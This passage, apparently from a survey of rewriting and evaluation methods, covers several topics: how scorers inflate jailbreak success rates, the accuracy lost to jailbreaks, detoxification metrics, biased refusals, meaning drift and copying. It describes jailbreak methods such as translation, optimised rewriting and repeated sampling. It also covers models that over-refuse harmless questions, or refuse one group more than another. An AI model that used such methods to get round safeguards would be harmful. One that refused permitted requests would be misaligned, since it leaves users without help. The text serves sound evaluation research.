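Mu concludes that breaking the judgement into steps improves agreement with people. JADES and StrongREJECT support this, but the HarmBench classifier did well with a single verdict, and JailbreakRadar's judge did much worse with three separate criteria. A response can meet one of those criteria merely by expressing willingness to help, so the content of the criteria probably matters as much as their number. All the responses were in English. The people who built each labelled set had also proposed one of the six scorers, though JADES came first on both sets.

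### When the choice of scorer decides the result

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, examined how much the choice of scorer affects published comparisons. They ran eight jailbreaks on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 requests each time. They measured success by keyword matching, by a trained classifier, and by the StrongREJECT rubric with Qwen3-30B as the judge. A request counted as a success if the scorer marked a response to it as successful.

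| Requests and models | Keyword | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated, all three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rewritten, Qwen3-8B | 100% | 8% | 4% |
| Unchanged, one response each, Llama 2-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unchanged, 100 responses each, Llama 2-7B | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Machine-translated requests ranked first of the eight methods when responses were scored by keyword, and last when they were scored by rubric. The group read 50 of Vicuna's responses to these requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. If a model receives the Python question in another language and replies "How do I kill a Python process that will not stop?", it has neither declined nor used a refusal phrase, but it has not explained how to end a process.

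The result for rewritten requests is even more relevant to optimised rewriting. The model itself judged whether a response was a refusal, and this judgement guided the search. On Qwen3-8B, the search produced a response without a refusal phrase for all 50 requests, but the rubric judge passed only two of the responses. The answers may have been too vague to count, or the rewritten requests may no longer have asked for the same thing, but the pass rates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. The gap was much smaller on Vicuna, where the same method scored 98 per cent by keyword and 64 per cent by rubric.

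Averaged over all eight methods, the success rate was 68.3 per cent by the keyword scorer, 26.8 per cent by the rubric judge and 20.0 per cent by the trained classifier. The classifier passed none of the responses obtained with one method, although the rubric judge passed 37.3 per cent of them. A low pass rate therefore doesn't prove that a scorer is usefully strict, because it may be failing good responses of a kind it handles badly.

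#### What an unchanged request can score

The last two rows of the table come from unaltered requests. With one response per request, Llama 2 scored zero on every measure. The group then sampled 100 responses per request at an ordinary randomness setting, and each of the 50 requests produced at least one response without a refusal phrase. Some of those responses were incoherent text containing words from the request.

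Given 100 tries, a rewriter that copied its source word for word would therefore have scored perfectly on the keyword measure, through repetition alone. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the unmodified request with the same number of responses as the altered one, so that a method gets no credit for the extra tries. This control takes little effort and removes one of the most common sources of false progress in developing rewriters.

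The scorer's errors explain only part of the rise. The rubric judge passed half of the requests, and an author who read the responses put the figure at about 42 per cent. The group describes that reading as informal and subjective, but it suggests that luck in sampling sometimes produced real answers, as well as false passes, for requests that the model had first refused.

#### How far to trust the rubric figures

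The methods in the comparison had between one and 25 tries per request, so the table cannot rank them fairly. In a follow-up on Vicuna, rewriting scored 64 per cent by rubric with five separate searches for each request, and 16 per cent with one. If each search had an independent 16 per cent chance of success, at least one of five would succeed about 58 per cent of the time, so extra tries could account for most of the difference. Another method rose from 32 to 66 per cent when the group allowed it five responses instead of one, and overtook rewriting.

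Nobody has checked the rubric judge against human labels in this setting. Souly and colleagues tested their rubric with a different model as the judge, so their results may not carry over to Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B also helped guide the search in some of the methods it later scored, which could have inflated their results. The experiment used 50 requests and three small models and was not repeated in full, so small differences mean little. But the gap between 96.0 and 2.7 per cent is far too large for these problems to explain, and the translated-back requests directly show the source of much of it.

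### Whether the answer is correct

Few studies test the fourth claim, because checking an answer to a dangerous question takes an expert and nobody knows how well the model would have answered without its safety training. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using maths and biology questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse these questions, used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and counted how many were right.

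They measured the loss of accuracy as

tax = (A_base − A_pass) / A_base

where A_base is the original model's accuracy and A_pass is the accuracy of the answers that the jailbreak obtained. Refusals do not enter A_pass, so a method that rarely gets an answer can still have a low tax if its few answers are good.

The tax varied widely between methods. The 70-billion-parameter model originally solved 93.9 per cent of a set of school maths problems. With one method that rewrites the prompt, the tax was about 91 per cent, so only about 8 per cent of the answers it obtained were correct. Other methods barely reduced accuracy, which shows that the instruction to refuse had not damaged the model's ability. The tax was no smaller for larger models and did not consistently increase with the difficulty of the problems.

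Across methods, how often a jailbreak got an answer had no clear relation to how accurate the answers were. Suppose one rewriter gets answers to 99 per cent of the maths problems with a tax of 91 per cent, and another gets answers to 50 per cent with no tax. The first yields about 8 correct answers per 100 problems and the second about 47, but an optimiser rewarded only for getting answers would choose the first.

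Teaching a model to refuse arithmetic could be criticised as artificial, so the group also tested refusals that came from a commercial model's own safety training. They reworded maths problems with alarming nouns until Claude 3.5 Haiku refused them, and made harmless versions with unicorns and gemstones for comparison. Two methods got answers to over 99 per cent of the alarming versions, but accuracy was up to 26 per cent lower than on the harmless ones. This loss is much smaller than in the most extreme Llama result, so its size depends on the setting.

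In 2024, Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training. Because this model would answer anyway, any fall in quality had to come from the altered prompt. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers from this one. They also lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions. Nikolić and colleagues found no such trend, possibly because they tested fewer methods and scored answers against known solutions instead of using a judge. In both studies, some jailbreaks got the model to answer but made the answer much worse.

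Some of the lost accuracy may come from rewrites that leave out part of the question. Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing some of the rewriters to change only the text around the question, but the rewriters may not always have complied. A wrong answer to a maths problem can therefore mean either that the model reasoned badly or that it solved a different problem.

### Toxicity classifiers in detoxification

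Because the pass score in detoxification usually depends only on the rewrite, a system can get a "non-toxic" label by deleting content. Deletion is often the right edit. For example, removing "damn" from "The damn bus is late again" preserves the meaning. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a collection of toxic Tatar texts and their detoxified versions, in which annotators recorded each edit as a deletion or a rewriting and accepted both. But removing "garbage" from "This update is garbage" leaves "This update is", which removes the writer's opinion along with the insult.

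*AMEND* tests a crude detoxifier that masks every word on a list of offensive terms. The measure of toxicity is whether any listed word remains, so this program scores a perfect 1.00. The full detoxification system, which uses a language model, scores only 0.88 on the same 100 sentences. The measure of content, which counts the words a rewrite shares with a human-written version, hardly separates the two, with 0.74 for the masking program and 0.76 for the full system.

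Only the fluency score reflects the problem, at 0.37 for masking and 0.99 for the system. The overall score multiplies all three measures for each sentence and averages the results, which gives 0.28 for masking and 0.66 for the system. But the fluency score uses simple rules, one of which penalises visible marks of deletion such as "[REMOVED]". A program that deleted the words without leaving a mark might escape most of that penalty. If its fluency score rose to the system's level and nothing else changed, its overall score would be about 0.73, higher than the system's. This rough calculation is not a result from the study, but it suggests that the overall score may depend heavily on one formatting rule.

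A shared task on detoxification in 2025 used a trained classifier in place of a word list. As *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* explains, the official measure was

J = mean(STA · SIM · FL)

where STA records whether the classifier labels the rewrite as non-toxic, SIM is the cosine similarity between the source and the rewrite, and FL is a fluency score. A zero on any of the three makes the product zero, so a clean label cannot make up for a complete loss of meaning. Partial losses are harder to catch. The similarity term uses LaBSE, the encoder whose accuracy fell so sharply on freer paraphrases in the tests with controlled edits, and a sentence with one word missing will usually stay close to its source.

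#### Agreement with people in nine languages

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such measures match human judgement. It used 100 toxic sentences in each of nine languages, including Amharic and Ukrainian, with rewrites by 20 systems from a detoxification competition. Native speakers had judged whether each rewrite was fluent and kept the meaning, and whether the source or the rewrite was more toxic.

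In every language, the competition's overall score matched human judgements less well than either of the two replacements the group proposed. This was largely because it measured fluency with chrF, which scores a rewrite by the characters it shares with a human-written version. A fluent rewrite in different words therefore scores badly, and chrF's correlation with human fluency ratings was close to zero in five of the languages, including English. The systems were also competition entries, so their developers had a reason to tune for the score, which may have further weakened that match.

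For toxicity, the old score was the classifier's probability that the rewrite was non-toxic. The new score also uses the classifier's results for the source and a human-written version. A rewrite gets 0 if the classifier rates it more toxic than its source, and 1 if it rates it no more toxic than the human version. The new score agreed better with human ratings in every language except English. Raters compared each rewrite with its source, which may explain part of the gain. They did not judge whether the rewrite was acceptable on its own, and a rewrite can be less toxic than its source but still too toxic to publish.

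In five languages, the embedding method that best matched human judgements of meaning compared a rewrite only with its source. Protasov and colleagues had expected a comparison with both the source and a human version to do better. They suspect that raters favour rewrites that stay close to the original wording. If so, the human labels share some of the metric's bias, and strong agreement between the two would not prove that either one measures meaning.

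Language models used as judges often did better than the classifier on toxicity. GPT-4.1-mini did well in all nine languages, and the new classifier-based score beat every general-purpose judge only in Chinese. The Russian result from the main collection was reversed on a second collection of Russian rewrites, where the classifier-based score beat both language models tested. A developer therefore cannot safely choose a toxicity scorer from a published ranking and has to test it on rewrites like their own. The new scores also need a human-written version of every text, which is practical for a fixed test set but rarely for training.

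### Refusals that count as clean

A refusal scorer fails a response that says "I can't assist with that request", but a toxicity classifier will normally pass it because the sentence is polite. If a score measures only harmful content, a model can satisfy it by declining to answer.

Kashif and colleagues examined the effect in audits of social bias, which often discard refusals before scoring. They gave three small models prompts about people with mental health conditions who were either American or North Korean. The prompts asked how the model would feel about, say, renting someone a room, or what a housing service should do for them. Only Llama 3.1-8B refused. On the first kind of prompt, it refused 43 of 60 times when the person was North Korean and 20 when American. On the second kind, it refused 58 and 33 times.

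The group then put the refusals back and scored them with seven instruments: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language models acting as judges. The toxicity classifier flagged none of the 154 refusals, and one word list, Bias-Lexicon, flagged four. Without the refusals, Bias-Lexicon's average score on the first kind of prompt was 2.16 times as high for responses about North Koreans as for responses about Americans. With the refusals included, the ratio fell to 1.95, so the model appeared to treat North Koreans more fairly, even though it declined to discuss them more often.

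The other word list, HurtLex, flagged every refusal and seemed to detect the difference, but only because the program split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list. Without that entry, the effect disappeared. Two of the four judges flagged most responses of every kind, so their verdicts carried little information, and the other two usually rated refusals as unbiased. Llama 3.1, acting as a judge, flagged 17 of the 154. In 10 of those, it identified the refusal itself as the harm, which shows that a judge can detect the problem but does so only occasionally.

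The unfairness is a difference in how often the model refuses each group, which no single response shows, so a more accurate judge would not fully solve this. The evidence comes from one model that refuses and two sets of prompts, so we can infer little from it about how common such differences are. The finding that content scorers pass polite refusals is more general, since it follows from what those scorers measure.

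The same gap affects rewriters. If a language model is asked to detoxify an abusive post and replies "I can't help with that", a toxicity classifier will probably label the reply as non-toxic. The reply then counts as a success in the pass score, even though it keeps none of the post's content. A similarity term should give this reply a low score, but a system that weights the pass score heavily might still accept it.

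Training can make a model refuse often when it previously refused only occasionally. Suppose that GRPO trains a model on a toxicity classifier's score alone, and that the model writes four responses to a question about how a war began. Three are sound answers that score 0.97, 0.95 and 0.98, and the fourth is a refusal that scores 1.00. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.975, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.018, so the refusal's advantage is about +1.39. Training therefore reinforces the refusal strongly, even though the scores differ by at most 0.05. Without the division, the reinforcement would be much weaker but would still favour refusing. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* provides related evidence that some models learned to avoid ordinary factual questions, although their proxy was a general model of human preferences and not a safety score.

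Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting both how often the model refuses for each group and how its responses score when it does answer. For training, the equivalent is to add a separate score for whether the response answers the request, so that the model scores lower when it refuses a harmless question. Neither remedy works well if every response must count as either a refusal or an answer. Among the responses that passed the filter on the first kind of prompt, 28 of 160 about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answered, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Kashif and colleagues would record these as a third category.

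## Meaning drift

Whether a change in meaning counts as drift depends on the task. Shortening "The 9.15 train to Leeds is late because of a signal fault" to "The Leeds train is late" is a good edit for a station display but a bad one for an engineer's log, because the engineer needs to know about the fault. Before a developer can measure drift, someone has to specify what the rewrite must keep.

### Kinds of drift

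Suppose the task is to reword the notice "Tenants must return both keys to Ms Patel by noon on Friday" without changing what tenants have to do.

| Kind of drift | Rewrite | What a tenant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | "Tenants must not return either key to Ms Patel." | Keep both keys |
| Weakened obligation | "Tenants may return both keys to Ms Patel by noon on Friday." | Decide not to bother |
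| Changed quantity | "Tenants must return one key to Ms Patel by noon on Friday." | Keep the other key |
| Changed name | "Tenants must return both keys to Ms Patil by noon on Friday." | Give the keys to the wrong person |
| Omission | "Tenants must return both keys to Ms Patel." | Miss the deadline |
| Addition | "Tenants must return both keys and the parking permit to Ms Patel by noon on Friday." | Hunt for a permit |
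| Generalisation | "Tenants must return building property to the staff this week." | Bring the wrong things, late |
| Changed purpose | "Why must tenants return both keys to Ms Patel by noon on Friday?" | Wonder about the answer |

Omissions, generalisations and weakened obligations are easy to miss because the rewrite is still true. If the source says "Tenants must return both keys by Friday", then "Tenants must return both keys" and "Tenants may return both keys" are also true. A reader who checks either rewrite for false statements will find none, but a tenant who relies on it could miss the deadline.

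Programs that swap words one at a time often cause several kinds of drift in one sentence. In an example from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), swaps changed a film review's phrase "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The first swap turns praise into a complaint, and the last uses the wrong sense of "ride".

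### Why a pass score favours drift

A cautious model answers far more requests than it refuses, so most rewrites that avoid a refusal also change the request. Only a few still get an answer to the original question.

A hypothetical system rewrites the earlier Python question, "How do I kill a Python process that will not stop?" It sends each candidate rewrite to the cautious model ten times and uses the share of responses that are not refusals as the pass score. Similarity is the F1 score for word overlap between the candidate and the source. The pass scores below are invented, but the similarities are calculated from the words. The reward uses λ = 0.5.

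| Candidate | Pass score | Similarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source with one comma added | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| "How do I force a hung Python process to terminate?" | 0.8 | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| "Why will my Python process not stop?" | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.28 |
| "What is a Python process?" | 1.0 | 0.38 | 1.19 |

The winning rewrite is a question about the cause of the problem instead of how to end the process, though a helpful model might give the command anyway. Even the question about what a Python process is, which doesn't help this user, ranks above the faithful rewrite.

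No similarity weight λ makes the faithful rewrite win here. It beats the "why" question only when λ exceeds about 12.6, but the copy with one comma already leads once λ exceeds about 1.6. On a graph of pass score against similarity, a weighted sum can only pick candidates on the outer edge, and the faithful rewrite lies below the straight line from the copy to the "why" question. Other scores could put it on the edge, but a developer cannot assume that a suitable weight exists.

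Drift is least likely when the refusal depends on one alarming word, such as "kill", because a faithful rewrite only has to replace that word. When a classifier rejects the content itself, every faithful rewrite keeps the content that caused the refusal. For example, a detoxifier might receive an angry but accurate complaint that a landlord keeps every tenant's deposit. After removing the insults, it can often raise the score further only by softening the accusation, perhaps to "The landlord sometimes keeps deposits." If the classifier is right to reject the content, a rewrite can pass only if its meaning has drifted or the classifier has misclassified it.

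### Meaning, label and intent

A rewrite can preserve the text's meaning, the label a classifier should give it, or the sender's goal. Developers often check one of these and assume the rewrite preserves the others too. It usually does, but it can preserve any one of them without the other two.

Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. If a teacher wrote the passage as an example of Modern English, the change also defeats the teacher's purpose.

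A rewrite can keep a text's label but lose its meaning. For example, a rewriter might turn "Light sleepers will love this quiet hotel" into "This hotel serves a wonderful breakfast". Both reviews are positive, so a sentiment classifier should give them the same label, but the rewrite no longer tells light sleepers that the hotel is quiet. Vijayaraghavan and Roy's rewrites had a milder form of this problem, since they kept the label far more reliably than the meaning.

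A speaker's intent can stay the same when the wording and literal meaning change. "Do you know what time it is?" is literally a question about someone's knowledge, and "Tell me the time, please" is a command. A classifier that separates questions from commands should label them differently, but in both cases the speaker wants to know the time.

The task determines which of the three matters. People who test a sentiment classifier mainly need the correct label to stay the same, because otherwise a changed prediction is not an error. The Python rewriter has to preserve the user's intent, which is harder to check because people who want different things can use the same words.

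### The 2020 re-evaluation of synonym substitution

Morris and colleagues examined two programs that replace words with synonyms until a classifier changes its label. GeneticAttack, from 2018, uses a genetic search, and TextFooler, from 2019, replaces the most influential words first. Both were supposed to preserve meaning, and their reported success rates were high. The classifiers, BERT and an older type of network called an LSTM, are now dated, but the problem the group found with the success rates is not specific to these classifiers.

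#### What the raters answered

Earlier studies often asked people how similar the two texts were. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, offered a ready-made form for this question, with answers from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Morris and colleagues argue that the question is misleading because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. People would then give a high rating to a sentence whose meaning had been reversed, for much the same reason that a word-overlap metric gives it a high score.

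The group instead showed raters both texts side by side, with the differing characters highlighted. Raters scored their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). The group required an average of at least 4 ("Agree"). Ten people rated each pair, and there were 100 successful rewrites for each combination of program and dataset.

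TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both significantly below 4. The raters often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer. The group does not report ratings of the same texts under both wordings, so the argument about the word "similar" is plausible but untested. Highlighting the differences may also have made raters stricter.

The rewrites had problems besides changes in meaning. A grammar checker found more errors in half of TextFooler's rewrites, and in about a third of GeneticAttack's, than in the originals. People shown a mix of real and altered film-review sentences could tell which were which 69.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

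#### Stricter limits

The group then tried to make TextFooler preserve meaning. The program already required a minimum cosine similarity between the embeddings of a word and its replacement, and another between the embeddings of the whole original and rewritten texts. To reset the minimum for words, the group asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and compared their answers with the words' cosine similarity. They raised the minimum from 0.5 to 0.9.

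With that limit in place, they generated rewrites at five limits on sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, using an encoder trained for similarity. They then had people rate 100 rewrites at each limit. Raters on average agreed that the meaning survived at 0.98, so this became the second limit. The adjusted program also rejected any rewrite in which the grammar checker found new errors.

| Dataset | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Success before | Success after |
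|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (entailment) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (entailment) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The success rate fell from over 80 per cent to under 20 on every dataset. The grammar check accounted for little of the drop, since switching it off raised success by less than two percentage points. Removing the sentence limit raised success to between 23 and 45 per cent, and removing the word limit raised it to between 53 and 87 per cent. Most of the original success therefore depended on swapping in words that people would not accept as replacements.

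Loose limits had also distorted comparisons between programs. TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack because it permitted more drift. When the group gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's did slightly better, succeeding 95.0 per cent of the time against 91.1 under the loose limits and 12.0 against 10.6 under the strict ones. However, it needed at least 40 times as many queries to the classifier as TextFooler's.

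#### How much of the success was false

On the film-review sentences, about seven in eight of the original successes disappeared. The share of original rewrites that had changed the meaning may be smaller, because a cosine limit of 0.98 also rejects many faithful rewrites, especially those that use different words. Cao's polar bear paraphrase, for example, would have fallen far short of that limit with one encoder. The strict program may have failed on some sources because its limits ruled out good rewrites too.

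This may also explain an apparent conflict with Morris's conclusion, from a study of second-order examples, that most reported failures were probably real. An average rating of 3.28 doesn't show what share of the rewrites were acceptable. Most could have been, even if a large minority were bad.

Some of the successes were clearly real. The classifier correctly labelled as negative a review that advised readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" switched the label to positive, although the advice was the same. In another review, the original TextFooler had turned "some clever bits" into "some clever smithereens". Under the strict limits, the program produced "some clever traits" instead, and the label still changed. That wording is awkward, but few readers would think the reviewer's verdict had changed.

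#### Training on the rewrites

Developers can also add such rewrites to the classifier's training data, giving each one the same label as its original. This should make the classifier less sensitive to rewording if the label is still correct. If "riveting" has become "baffling" and the label is still "positive", the classifier learns from a mislabelled example.

Morris and colleagues used the 9,595 training sentences from the film-review collection as sources. TextFooler produced 7,382 examples, and the stricter, adjusted version produced 825. They added each set to the original data, trained BERT from five random starting points, and averaged the results. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences, while the adjusted version's examples slightly raised it. Morris and colleagues present this as a clear contrast in their introduction, but they write in the results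 section that neither set had a strong effect.

The comparison also does not separate the quality of the examples from their quantity, because TextFooler's set was nine times as large. Sampling 825 examples from it would have been a fairer test. Neither set made the classifier significantly harder to fool, although TextFooler's developers had reported that training on its examples helped. Morris and colleagues found large differences between training runs and suggest that the earlier result may have come from a single lucky run.

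### When some of the meaning should change

Detoxification is supposed to change part of the meaning. Changing "This update is garbage" to "This update is poor" removes the contempt and keeps the complaint. Changing it to "This update is good" also removes the contempt, but turns the complaint into praise. Many metrics cannot distinguish an intended change from an error, so they penalise both.

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent tested this in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (2025, later published as *Mind the Style Gap*), on tasks such as making a text more polite, more formal, or less toxic. They built 500 examples, each with human ratings. For every source text, one rewrite changes the style a lot and is meant to keep the content. Another makes a smaller change and stays closer to the original wording, but has a planted error that replaces, omits, or invents a key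 fact.

One task is to make a headline about the Chinese president having lunch with the Brazilian president more positive. In the rewrite with the planted error, he enjoys lunch with the Brazilian first lady. The intended good rewrite shows how hard it is to separate style from content. It has the two presidents strengthening "important ties over lunch", but the original mentions no ties, and a strict editor would call them an invention.

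Raters judged how well each rewrite kept the content "unrelated to the style or attribute change", not whether the two texts meant the same. Agreement between raters was high. The table gives the correlation between each metric and the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement in direction and 0 is none. The first column averages five older collections of system output.

| Metric | Older collections | New test set | Detoxification part |
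|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| Cosine similarity (LaBSE) | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 as a judge | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

BERTScore looks like the best choice on the older collections, where the language-model judge has no advantage, but it is nearly useless on the new set, where the judge does very well. Pauli and colleagues suspect that good rewrites in the older collections happened to stay close to their sources, so a metric could do well just by measuring closeness.

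The new test set has the opposite bias, because its rewrites with errors were designed to stay closer to the original wording. A metric based on wording will therefore rank them too high. Frias's first test of embeddings had the same flaw, and the 2×2 design that corrected it would have been fairer here too. The near-zero correlations do not show how these metrics perform on typical rewrites. They are more relevant to optimised ones, because an optimiser rewarded for similarity will favour errors that leave most of the wording unchanged. The detoxification figures are rough because they come from only 50 examples.

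The judge had the advantage of an instruction that described the intended change, much like the one the raters received. Pauli and colleagues also propose a cheaper method that takes the task into account. It gives a language model the source and one of three instructions: rewrite the text in the new style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. Under each instruction, the method reads off the probability that the model assigns to every token of the rewrite. The content score is

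C = (1/n) · Σ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

where n is the number of tokens. A token lowers the score substantially only if it is unlikely under all three instructions. The word "enjoys" is a likely way to make the headline more positive, but "first lady" is an unlikely result of any of them. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.57 on the new test set and 0.49 on its detoxification part, but only 0.09 for changes of sentiment.

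*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for sentiment and detoxification in English, Hindi and Bengali. Language-model judges and metrics borrowed from other tasks gave better insight than the field's usual metrics.

### Checking what a rewritten prompt asks

Building benchmarks for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, sometimes requires an even larger change in meaning. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) rewrote harmful prompts, which they call seeds, into 80,000 harmless ones that models might still refuse. One seed is a question about how to break into a house, and in its rewrite the user has lost their keys and needs to get into their own home. The rewrite has to change the purpose of the request, so high similarity to the seed would not be evidence of success.

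Cui and colleagues therefore check whether the new prompt is safe, but they don't describe any check on how close it stays to the seed. Three language models from different companies act as judges. Each explains its reasoning and then classifies the prompt, and the majority decides. The judges sometimes flagged prompts because of a word instead of the request, as with a question about which stock trading methods are illegal. So a fourth model, without safety training, answers each flagged prompt, and the prompt goes into the benchmark if the judges find the answer safe.

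This second check keeps harmless prompts that would otherwise be rejected, but it depends on the quality of the fourth model's answer. If that model misinterprets a harmful request or answers it vaguely, the judges may rate the response as safe and admit the prompt.

In a trial with 100 prompts, the three-model vote accepted 96 per cent of the safe ones and 16 per cent of the toxic ones. The group estimates that fewer than 10 per cent of the rewrites are toxic before the check. With 100 toxic prompts in every 1,000, the share of accepted prompts that are toxic would be

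(100 × 0.16) / (900 × 0.96 + 100 × 0.16) ≈ 1.8%

The percentages imply that only 25 of the trial prompts were toxic, so the 16 per cent estimate represents just four prompts. The correct label was also the majority view of three hired workers, one of the researchers and the vote itself, which makes the vote look somewhat better than it is.

The benchmark's hard subset could have a higher share of toxic prompts, because it contains only prompts that at least three leading models refused, and models refuse toxic prompts more often. Two experts read all 1,319 prompts in the subset, and 38 (2.9 per cent) were flagged by at least one of them. After another look, the group considered only about nine debatable. One asks for ways to "legally bypass customs procedures", which could mean joining a trusted-traveller scheme or avoiding inspection. More careful reading cannot settle such a case, because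 the wording is consistent with both aims.

Human judgements were also uncertain. The three hired workers agreed with one another only 43 per cent of the time, and each matched the majority label on 71 to 78 per cent of the prompts. They judged a request for "controversial methods for gaining wealth quickly" to be about something illegal, though day trading would be a fair answer. Cui and colleagues attribute such errors to a lack of specialist knowledge, so they preferred the language models.

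A safety check is enough for a benchmark of harmless prompts, but it does not show that a rewrite changed only what was intended. That stronger guarantee is necessary for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), which compares prompts that models refuse because the subject is fictional, prompts that models refuse because the subject is sensitive, and matched prompts that models answer. If the matched prompts also differed in topic or phrasing, the researchers could not tell which difference caused the measured effects.

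They first tested 269 sets of four prompts on six models and kept the 213 that produced the expected refusals and answers every time. That filter checks only behaviour, so people also reviewed a random sample of 75 sets. They asked whether the reason for refusal was the only substantive difference between the two refused prompts. The researchers compared these judgements with those of a language model using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

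κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed rate of agreement and P_e is the rate expected by chance. If two judges agreed on 95 per cent of the sets, and chance alone would produce 72 per cent agreement, kappa would be 0.23/0.28, or about 0.82. The study reports the same value, which indicates strong agreement between the people and the model. Kappa can be high whether many sets pass or few.

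## Trivial edits and copying

A rewriter can avoid meaning drift by changing nothing, or nothing that matters. A rewrite that keeps the meaning but leaves the task undone is a trivial edit, however many characters it changes. Suppose the cautious model refuses "How do I kill a Python process that will not stop?" because of the word "kill". Replacing "kill" with "end" changes only one of the eleven words but completes the task. "I have a Python process that will not stop, so how do I kill it?" rearranges the sentence and adds several words, but it is a trivial edit because it keeps the word that caused the refusal.

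Whether an edit is trivial also depends on the task. Adding a comma does not help with the refused question, but it may be the only correction a proofreader needs to make.

### Why copying scores well

The source is perfectly similar to itself, it is usually fluent because a person wrote it, and it sometimes passes already. Under the basic objective, a copy scores pass(x) + λ. A rewrite y therefore beats the copy only if

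pass(y) − pass(x) > λ · (1 − sim(x, y))

If λ = 0.5 and a toxicity classifier already rates a mildly rude post 0.9 for acceptability, a rewrite can raise the pass score by at most 0.1. Any rewrite with a similarity below 0.8 therefore scores lower than an unchanged copy, however good it is.

Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, showed how well copying can score on published measures. In one test, which involved changing how formal a sentence is, they compared two recent systems, UNMT and DLSM, with a program that copies every source sentence and a deliberately useless one. The useless program copies each source sentence with a probability of 40 per cent and otherwise returns a random sentence in the target style. The similarity column compares outputs with human-written rewrites.

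| System | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | Mean of the averages | Per-sentence product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the source | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |

Copying beats both real systems easily on similarity and fluency, and fails only on style. The useless program then covers that weakness with its random sentences. It comes out slightly ahead when the three scores are averaged over the whole test set first and then combined by a geometric mean. (On a second test, imitating Shakespeare, it beat only one of the two systems.)

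Multiplying each sentence's style and similarity scores before averaging exposes trivial outputs that separate averages can hide. Suppose half the outputs are copies with a style score of 0 and a similarity score of 1, and the other half are random sentences with a style score of 1 and a similarity score of 0. Both averages are 0.5, but every product is 0. Only three of the 23 style-transfer papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed reported absolute results combined sentence by sentence.

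### A query rewriter that stopped rewriting

While developing SAGE, their search-query rewriter, Wang and colleagues reproduced two earlier training methods and found that the models tended to settle on returning the user's query unchanged. Copying scored well because the retriever, the program that finds the documents, already did well with the original queries. Those queries scored 0.663 on HotpotQA, and six of the nine general language models in the comparison lowered that score by rewriting them, Qwen3-8B to as little as 0.430. A model whose rewrites are usually worse than the original will learn to copy the original. Better rewrites were possible, though, as GPT-4.1's scored 0.712.

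The group names two further causes. One earlier method told the model to keep the query if it could not find a better one, and many retrievers had been trained on these same benchmarks. That training made them sensitive to phrasing, so even a sound rewording could lower the score.

Their remedy combined a new prompt, which encouraged the model to explore, with a fixed penalty p for copying:

r_final = r_base − p if y = x, and r_base otherwise

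They give p as 0.05 in describing the method and 0.02 in the experiment that tests it.

| Setting | Queries changed | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt says to keep good queries | 50.9% | 0.671 |
| Prompt encourages exploration | 95.1% | 0.694 |
| Same prompt, with the penalty | 99.8% | 0.692 |

The prompt eliminated most of the copying. The penalty removed nearly all the remaining copies, and the ranking score fell by 0.002, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the original queries were already the best available. If so, the penalty discouraged copying even where it was the right answer.

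A penalty written this way applies only when the two texts are identical, so adding a single comma or space avoids it. Wang and colleagues report no test for near-copies. If any difference counts as a change, the share of queries changed cannot reveal them either.

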